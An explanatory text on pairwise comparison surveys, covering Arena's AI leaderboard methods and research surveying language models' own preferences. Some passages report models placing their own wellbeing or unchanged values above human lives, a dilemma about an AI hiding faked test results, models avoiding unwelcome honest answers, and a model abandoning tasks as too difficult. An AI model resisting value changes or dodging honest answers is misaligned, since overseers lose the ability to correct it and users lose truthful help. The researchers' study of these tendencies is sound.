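Dropping the ratio question would remove the exaggerated answers, but would not show how much money each project deserves. If 95% of jurors preferred one project to another, dividing the money in proportion to the projects' Bradley-Terry strengths would give the first 19 times as much, even if those jurors thought it only slightly better.

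The newer website, Verdict, first asks jurors to name the three projects they consider most valuable, so that it can collect more data on those likely to get the most money. It also shows project summaries, which jurors liked, and an AI model's suggested answer to each comparison. The model bases its suggestions on an existing ranking, which the developer told it to depart from less than 10% of the time. If jurors follow the suggestions, their votes will look like independent support for the old ranking. Showing the suggestion only after the juror has answered would avoid this.

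Better design didn't solve the shortage of jurors. Despite wide publicity, only about 20 people completed the process in roughly three months. The developer recommends requiring every project to provide a juror before it can receive money. These jurors would know the software well, but they would also have a financial interest in the result. The organisers could reduce this conflict by never showing jurors their own project or its close competitors.

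## Ranking AI models by people's votes

Arena, a website that ranks AI models by its users' votes, is a very large pairwise survey. It began as Chatbot Arena and later used the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the one that, in the words of Arena's *How It Works*, "best fits your needs". The site then reveals the models' names. Anyone can vote as often as they like, but Arena counts only votes cast before the names appear.

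On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Each vote compares two models, so the average was about 43,000 comparisons per model.

Everyone who judged an idea in New York's survey read the same text. Arena's voters write their own prompts and judge models by the answers, so the ranking depends on what people ask as well as on which answers they like.

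### From votes to points

Under Arena's official policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have equal chances of appearing in a pair, though Arena can show new and leading ones more often. Developers can also test unreleased models under codenames, but at least one model in every pair must be public.

Before calculating scores, Arena removes some votes, including those where an answer revealed the model's identity and those from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the remaining votes together, so the scores, unlike Elo ratings, don't depend on the order of the votes.

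The table converts leads on the usual Elo scale into expected vote shares, with examples from the November leaderboard.

| Lead in points | Example | Expected share for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) over Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 51% |
| 34 | Gemini 4 Carbon over Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 55% |
| 100 | – | 64% |
| 222 | Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 78% |
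| 400 | – | 91% |

These shares count a tie as half a win for each model. If 30% of votes were ties, a 7-point lead would mean the first model wins 36% of the time and loses 34%. Confirming such a small lead from direct votes alone would take about 10,000 votes.

Arena can list a new model after 1,000 votes, when its score still has a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way. A model that scored 1,505 on so few votes could be as good as the leader. To show this uncertainty, Arena gives each model a rank spread, the range from its best to its worst plausible rank. Arena calculates the spread by checking whether the models' confidence intervals overlap, but this method can miss differences between models that a direct test would detect.

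### Length and formatting

People tend to vote for longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, which collects votes from registered users during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. This doesn't prove that length itself wins votes, because the longer answers may also have been better.

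To separate the two, both leaderboards add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Here s_i and s_j are the models' scores, each d is a difference between the two answers, such as their difference in length, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The software estimates the effects and the scores together. It can separate them because a model that usually writes longer answers will sometimes give the shorter one.

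For example, suppose two models would split the votes evenly if their answers were equally long, but one usually writes more, which adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning. It then wins 57% of the votes and leads by 52 points in an ordinary fit, but the fit adjusted for length gives both models the same score. LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced a version that adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists.

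Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because its users tended to prefer slower answers. They may have taken a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of six models in September 2025. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
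| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The adjusted scores estimate which model people would prefer if both answers looked alike and arrived at the same time. The adjustment can remove credit for real merit as well as for superficial appeal. An answer may be longer because it contains more information, or slower because the model checked its work. Scale AI acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could also explain the link between style and votes.

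In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it went back to ranking search models without adjusting for style while it studied the difference.

### The prompt mix as a hidden weight

Arena's ranking uses every vote, so common types of prompts influence it more than rare ones. Expert-level prompts, for example, made up only 5.5% of all prompts when Arena introduced a leaderboard for them in November 2025.

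Suppose model X gets 52% of the votes against model Y on ordinary prompts but only 40% on expert ones. If 5.5% of the prompts are expert ones, X gets 51.3% of the votes overall and ranks higher. If 20% were, X would get 49.6% and Y would rank higher, even though the models and people's tastes had stayed the same. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how often visitors bring each kind of task to the site.

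Scale AI found that versions of Claude that spent extra time thinking did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give them an overall advantage. Only 12.4% of the prompts were about coding and 4.0% about reasoning.

The mix can also change when a site collects votes in a new way. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons of two random models, and in May it began counting these votes. The new prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, so it added terms to the fit to correct both biases. A model's score could therefore shift in May even if the model hadn't changed.

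Restricting who votes can make a ranking more relevant. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians asked their own medical questions and compared models' answers. About a third of the questions asked for medical knowledge or evidence, another third were about treatment, and a fifth described cases that needed a diagnosis. Because the clinicians chose what to ask, frequent questions still counted more, but they were the questions frequent in a relevant group.

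The drawback was a much smaller sample. With 1,571 votes on 12 models, each model appeared about 260 times, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 40 points either way. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to first. Wu and colleagues call the rankings stable because the scores before and after the adjustment correlated at 0.96. That is fair for the list as a whole, but we can't tell from these data which model came first.

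Expert voters don't necessarily vote based on accuracy. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. Some clinicians may have found both answers accurate and chosen on other grounds.

Another approach is to fix the tasks in advance. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of which are past work by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators compare two AI agents' work on the same project and judge which is closer to completing it, or which is better if both succeed. The researchers calculate Elo scores from these judgements.

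The evaluators also compare each agent's work with the freelancer's, which gives the ranking an absolute standard that Arena's scores lack. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the freelancer on only 2.5% of projects. That figure is over a year old, but it shows that an agent could lead the ranking while failing at almost every project.

A designed sample also has weights, because the success rate counts each project once, whether it cost $50 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report the total value of the projects an agent completes. They left out work that requires dealing with other people, so the index provides little evidence about such jobs.

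### Unequal sampling and private testing

According to its policy, Arena reweights votes so that how often each pair appears doesn't bias the scores. This addresses the earlier problem that showing some pairs more often can change the winner when people disagree. But reweighting can't add missing comparisons, such as those between a retired model and models added later. The relative scores of those models depend entirely on chains of other comparisons.

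A more serious dispute is about how developers test models before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, argues that a handful of companies gained an unfair advantage because they could test several private versions of a model, 27 in one case, and choose which result to make public.

The highest of several scores tends to be too high, just as the top ten ideas in a survey tend to score lower the next time. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes come in. That is plausible. By a rough calculation, if 50 equally good versions got 3,000 votes each, luck would put the top scorer about 14 points too high, or about 25 points with 1,000 votes each.

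The 11-point boost is larger than the current gap between first and second place, though LMArena calls it minimal. The company has a stronger case for rejecting a much larger figure of over 100 points, which it says came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

If the private versions really differ in quality, the developer also gains an advantage that new votes won't remove. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, though "best" here means the one Arena's visitors like most on the prompts they happen to write. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from Arena had ignored the main point. He argued that letting companies publish only their best result gives them a strong incentive to aim for the leaderboard and hides their other results from the public.

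The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena favours large companies. LMArena replied that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, a smaller company, in early 2025. It also rejected the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models on the leaderboard and gave 40.9% instead. That figure includes models such as Llama and Gemma whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

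Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy, a model that its developer tested privately has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough votes after release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it can't stop the test or withhold the score. Developers can still test several private versions and get conversation data from Arena for those tests.

Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year, and AI developers are among the customers. This doesn't show that money affects the ranking, but it makes outside checks more important. The company has published part of its data and its scoring code, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes. Outsiders can therefore check the method but can't recalculate the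 whole leaderboard.

### How few votes can decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm that the leader changes. The table shows some of the results, including one from basketball for comparison.

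| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Web design leaderboard | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search leaderboard | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

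In the Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied for first place. The one in second had lost one vote to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Removing those two votes put it first. Such upsets have the largest effect because a loss to a much weaker model lowers a score almost twice as much as a loss to an equally strong one.

Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader. Their result mainly shows that the leader had no meaningful lead. More votes alone wouldn't make such a ranking much more robust by this measure, because the share of votes that must be removed to change the leader depends mostly on the gap in scores.

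The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that its questions and expert judges made it so. But MT-bench compared only six models, and its ranking may be more robust simply because the gap between the top two was wider.

### Whether better-liked answers are more often correct

The best evidence in favour of pairwise rankings comes from questions with known answers. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five established tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. They did this in two ways:

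1. They marked the models' answers against the correct ones and ranked the models by accuracy.
2. They showed pairs of answers to another language model, without the correct answer, and asked which was more likely to be right. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its choices.

On four of the tests, the two rankings disagreed on only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models. On the fifth, SimpleQA, they disagreed on 20%, but the judge was a small model that could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. When the same judge marked each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing two, they disagreed on 38%. So a judge that can rarely answer the questions itself can still produce a useful ranking by comparing answers. With a stronger judge, marking answers one at a time worked about as well as comparing them, or slightly better.

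Adjusting for style, or for a judge's preference for models from its own company, changed the rankings little. This is surprising, because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose by correctness. Using only those comparisons, Remeli and Hardt still recovered much of the accuracy ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all the comparisons).

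Part of the explanation is that less accurate models often kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer. In an experiment, adding such repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong. It had no clear effect when only one was right. The judge was therefore relying partly on repetition, a sign of poor quality that happened to go with low accuracy. Developers could remove the repetition without making a model more accurate, and the judge would then lose this clue.

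The study supports pairwise comparison as a method more than it supports Arena's ranking. Remeli and Hardt used language models as judges and told them to look for correctness, while Arena's voters are people who choose whichever answer they prefer. Many of Arena's prompts, such as requests for a poem, have no correct answer. Remeli and Hardt also dropped models until every remaining pair differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. Restoring the dropped models had only a limited effect in a check on one test. Still, separating clearly different models is easier than ordering Arena's top 15, which are within 34 rating points of each other. The study also did not test models that developers had trained specifically to win comparisons.

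### Choosing a model for a particular task

A model with a 100-point lead over another should get 64% of the votes between them on Arena's mix of prompts, when their answers are similar in style. Its chance of being better for a given person's work may be different, because the leading model might win 90% of comparisons on recipes and lose most of those on tax law. Different users may therefore need different models at the top, a problem that the pluralistic leaderboards described earlier try to address.

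Arena's separate leaderboards for coding, medicine, law and other subjects are a better guide for someone with a specific need, though they have fewer votes and wider margins of error. Price may also matter more than a small lead. On the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 5 cents for a typical task and MiMo-V2.6-Pro about 1 cent. Gemini scored 46 points higher, but voters would still be expected to prefer MiMo's answer about 43% of the time.

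The most direct test is to compare the two or three best candidates' answers to one's own prompts, with the models' names hidden. For work with correct answers, checking the answers is better than voting on them. If the choice is a matter of preference, 30 prompts will reveal only a large difference, because one model would have to win at least 21 of them for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

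## Surveying AI models about their own preferences

Researchers also give pairwise surveys to language models, asking which of two outcomes, values or tasks they prefer. "Prefer" here means only that a model tends to choose one option over the other. Its choices alone can't show whether it feels anything about either.

A model can answer thousands of pairs without fatigue, and each answer costs very little. For *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on 20 models for about $800. Researchers can often show a model every pair many times, which removes the shortage of votes that limits most surveys of people.

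Giving one model the same prompt 1,000 times shows precisely how it responds to that prompt, but not how it would respond to another. A survey of people puts the same question to a sample of respondents, but a single model is only one respondent, so the researcher has to sample wordings, option orders and answer formats instead. A bootstrap should resample these variations rather than individual answers.

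Option order affects some models much more than others. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models real dilemmas from Reddit and found that about 92.5% of choices stayed the same when the two options were swapped. But Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several of their 20 models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models frequently gave different weights to identical investment portfolios when their labels or positions changed.

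Showing every pair in both orders keeps position from favouring either option. But a model that always picks the first option will then split every pair 50-50, just as if it chose at random, so researchers should report how often the choice changed when the order was reversed. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and added a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena did for voters who favoured the answer on the left.

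### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 23 models about 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and used earlier answers to choose informative pairs. They then fitted a Thurstone model with a separate average and spread for each outcome. They call the average the outcome's utility.

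Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting better in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They conclude that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense".

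The low rate of circular answers shows that one ranking describes the answers well, but not that the ranking guides the model's behavior. A model that can accurately recall city populations would also give almost no circular answers about which of two cities is larger, but those answers would not be preferences. Including both very good and very bad outcomes in the list also makes many of the comparisons easy, which lowers the rate of circular answers.

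The most striking results are the exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

"Utility Engineering" calculated how many units of one good were worth as much to a model as one unit of another. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

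A rate like this can come from a weak preference. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(gap in b / a). Suppose a is 0.2, the gap in b is 0.46, and every outcome has a spread of 1. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but the model would choose to save one Japanese person over one American only 63% of the time, and ten Americans over one American also only 63% of the time. The extreme rate would come mainly from the model's near-indifference to the number of lives, which is worrying in itself but is not strong favouritism.

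### Do the scores survive a different question?

Mazeika and colleagues' results held up when they changed the language, phrasing and option labels. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead told five models to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave them no such task. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes.

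The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were larger for human lives and animals than for world events like nuclear war. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings, preventing a change to an AI's values came above preventing one death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, two in the video script, and none in the other contexts.

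Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, exchange rates differed by a factor of 2.47 between the highest and lowest of five contexts. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. They calculated these rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, which differs from calculating how many American lives equal one Japanese life. The safer conclusion is that rankings within a category depend on context, and that a survey with no context captures only one of several possible rankings. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that part of the shift may come from models predicting what a Reddit post would argue, and that they can't separate this from a change in the model's own preferences.

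In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the question the same and varied the outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. To give an invented example, the versions might range from a treatment that slightly eases an illness to one that cures it. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, an outcome's win rate against a given statement should never fall as the versions get better.

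On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test, but when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. People showed a similar gap in the replications of Hsee's experiments with separate and side-by-side offers. So this kind of inconsistency doesn't prove that a respondent has no preferences.

A single small dip also fails a sequence, even if the win rate otherwise rises steadily. GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chat training, passed only 10.1% of the time, although a rising curve fitted its results better than those of most other models. But a sequence passes if the win rate stays at 0% or 100%, even though the model hasn't responded to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning turned on, but its average win rates were unusually flat.

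Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Wang and colleagues, however, measured circular preferences among tasks and found that coherence rose with capability. Both results can be right, because a model may rank a fixed list well and still react unevenly to small changes in the items.

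### One ranking or several

Inconsistent answers may also come from a mixture of rankings, like the votes of a city with two camps. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair in four lists of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

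Chawla and colleagues used a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. Any statistical model that gives each option one score and the same kind of noise satisfies this rule. In nearly all cases, the language models' choices broke it more often than chance would explain, and they still broke it when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

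This doesn't rule out the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows unequal spreads. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a spread of 3 while B and C have spreads of 0.1. A then beats B 63% of the time and B nearly always beats C, but A beats C only 75% of the time. Unequal spreads can't explain circular majorities, however. Chawla and colleagues report one from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to have the car kill a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

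They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings, which often predicted left-out choices better than a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's choices needed one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B's nearly five, though in simulations the method was less reliable with five rankings than with up to four. Chawla and colleagues interpret the mixture as a sign of plural preferences. But OLMo 3 7B's choices also needed nearly five rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. Those rankings probably reflect different guesses or shortcuts, and so could some of the rankings for the moral dilemmas.

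### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared what models say they value with what they choose in specific situations. Their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, has 3,000 dilemmas written by an AI model. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has faked test results, but reporting it would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. They then linked each action to some of 16 values, such as truthfulness or care. Choosing to report the fraud counts as a win for truthfulness over protection, and they used these wins to calculate an Elo rating for each value.

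They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, using five wordings for every pair. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in their dilemma choices. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the rankings seem unrelated rather than opposed.

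Chiu and colleagues call the models' choices in dilemmas revealed preferences, although the models only answered questions about imagined situations. The ratings also depend on how the dilemmas combine values. If privacy often appears on the same side as obeying the law, its rating rises with wins that may have little to do with privacy. A stated-preference question compares privacy with truthfulness in the abstract, so the two methods may measure different things even when a model answers both consistently.

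Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, investigated how much of this difference came from forced choice. They used the same values and dilemmas with 24 models, and in some versions let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends". They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
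| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer the questions about values neutrally, the models did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The remaining answers matched the models' choices in dilemmas better than the forced answers had, which suggests that many of the forced answers were close to guesses. Part of the gap that Chiu and colleagues measured therefore came from making models choose between abstract words.

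The low correlations in the last row are harder to interpret. If a model gives neutral answers to 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices are left for ranking 16 values, and noise alone could push the correlation to around zero. The high rate of neutral answers is more informative, because it shows that many models don't pick a side in these dilemmas unless they have to, though "it depends" can also be a considered answer to a hard question.

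Telling the models their own stated rankings before the dilemmas didn't reliably bring their choices closer to those rankings, and it consistently moved Claude models' choices further from them.

### Which tasks models choose

Surveys about tasks can be more realistic because the model can do the task it picks. In the *System Card* (2025) released with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes showing the model pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely impact, and telling it to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic calculated Elo ratings over 75 rounds.

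The list included tasks such as "Do nothing", and Anthropic used their average rating as the zero point. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% scored below zero, compared with 7.9% of those with a positive impact. The model also preferred tasks that left it free to do anything, and weakly preferred easier tasks. A task's topic and type made no consistent difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a larger survey with 3,600 tasks. Anthropic based 3,170 of them on common kinds of real use and added 430 on unusual subjects, including harmful requests and tasks that gave the model a lot of freedom. The survey used 50 rounds of Swiss pairing. If every task appeared once per round, there were 90,000 comparisons, or about 1.4% of the possible pairs. Swiss pairing can exaggerate the spread of scores, so the order of the tasks is more trustworthy than the size of the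 gaps between their scores.

Another AI model scored every task on seven features. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted which tasks the models chose. Of the four Claude models in the comparison, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks and was the only one with a significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency. Opus 4 had a weak preference for easier tasks, but its survey used different tasks. Difficult tasks also tended to be more novel and complex, and Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview prefers substantial tasks to trivial ones. However, several people at Anthropic reported that in ordinary use the model had given up on a task, saying it was too difficult.

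Anthropic repeated the survey with five other wordings. Most of the rankings correlated with the original at 0.73 to 0.89, but the correlation was 0.48 when the question asked which task was most helpful. In one case, the model chose to develop an art installation about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter, although it described the filter as more useful.

A small replication tested whether the answer format matters. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks: Opus 4's five highest-rated and five lowest-rated examples, doing nothing, and doing anything they liked. The models answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice, and didn't have to complete the tasks. Every other task stayed on the same side of "do nothing" in both formats and for both models, but the distances from "do nothing" sometimes differed substantially. Agreement about the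 side is easy to get with tasks from the two extremes. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left few votes for ranking them.

Wang and colleagues required models to start on the task they chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. This problem lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question without it about 86% of the time. More capable models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative.

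Almost every model most preferred what the researchers call "leisure" questions. To create them, the researchers let the models write about anything, then used a language model to invent questions that would produce similar texts. The other questions in that comparison came from people on Quora. Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions, so the leisure questions may have won partly because a language model wrote them.

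### Dispositions, trained answers or products of forced choice

There are at least three ways to interpret these results. A model may have a real disposition, a tendency that also affects its behaviour when nobody asks about it. It may have learned how an AI assistant is supposed to answer questions about preferences. Or it may have no tendency either way, and the forced choice turns small details of the prompt into an apparent preference. Each explanation may be right for some pairs.

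The interpretations predict different results in four tests.

| Test | Real disposition | Trained way of answering | Product of forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow "about equal" | Clear choices remain | Clear choices or a standard neutral answer | Most choices disappear |
| Change the wording, order and format | Ranking mostly holds | Ranking holds in similar conversations | Ranking changes |
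| Tell the model to choose at random | Differences shrink | Differences shrink | Differences may remain |
| Observe other behaviour | Same tendency appears | Tendency may not appear | No matching tendency |

Maiya and colleagues used the random instruction as the control in *Open Character Training*. None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, a real disposition can depend on context, and a model with real preferences may still fail to follow an instruction to choose at random.

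In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran the fourth test on seven models. They first ranked outcomes for each model, and the scores predicted 94.4% of left-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. AI judges compared work done for high-ranking and low-ranking outcomes without knowing which was which.

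Work done for a high-ranking outcome beat work done for a low-ranking one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, because when the prompt also appealed to them to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt. Zhou and Ackerman report that offering high-ranking outcomes also produced no better work than offering nothing. The comparison with offering nothing matters because many of the outcomes were lives saved in different countries or religions, so even a low-ranking outcome might be worth working for.

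Work that would fund a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks.

The aversion to harmful tasks is therefore the most likely of these preferences to be a real disposition. It appears in both system cards, in both answer formats and in the quality of models' work, and Opus 4 also tended to end potentially harmful conversations when it could. Anthropic trained its models to avoid harm, but a trained disposition can still be real. Rankings of abstract values seem much more like products of forced choice, since many of them disappear when models can give a neutral answer. The exchange rates between lives are in doubt because they vary with context and similar rankings didn't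 affect how well models worked.

Wang and colleagues argue that some task preferences, such as the aversion to tedium, were not a goal of training, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Deliberate training is therefore an unlikely cause, but models also learn from a vast amount of text by people who complain about tedious work. A model could be imitating those people when it chooses between tasks, yet do the tedious task just as well when it has no choice.

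A more direct test would be to train a copy of a model to give different survey answers, then give the original and the copy ordinary work that never mentions preferences. If the copy's work changes in the same direction as its answers, the survey was measuring something that also guides behaviour. If only the answers change, it was probably measuring just how the model responds to survey questions. Mazeika and colleagues did part of this when they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which also reduced its political bias in scenarios outside the training data. A further study could look for the change in work where the model has no reason to think anyone is asking what it prefers.
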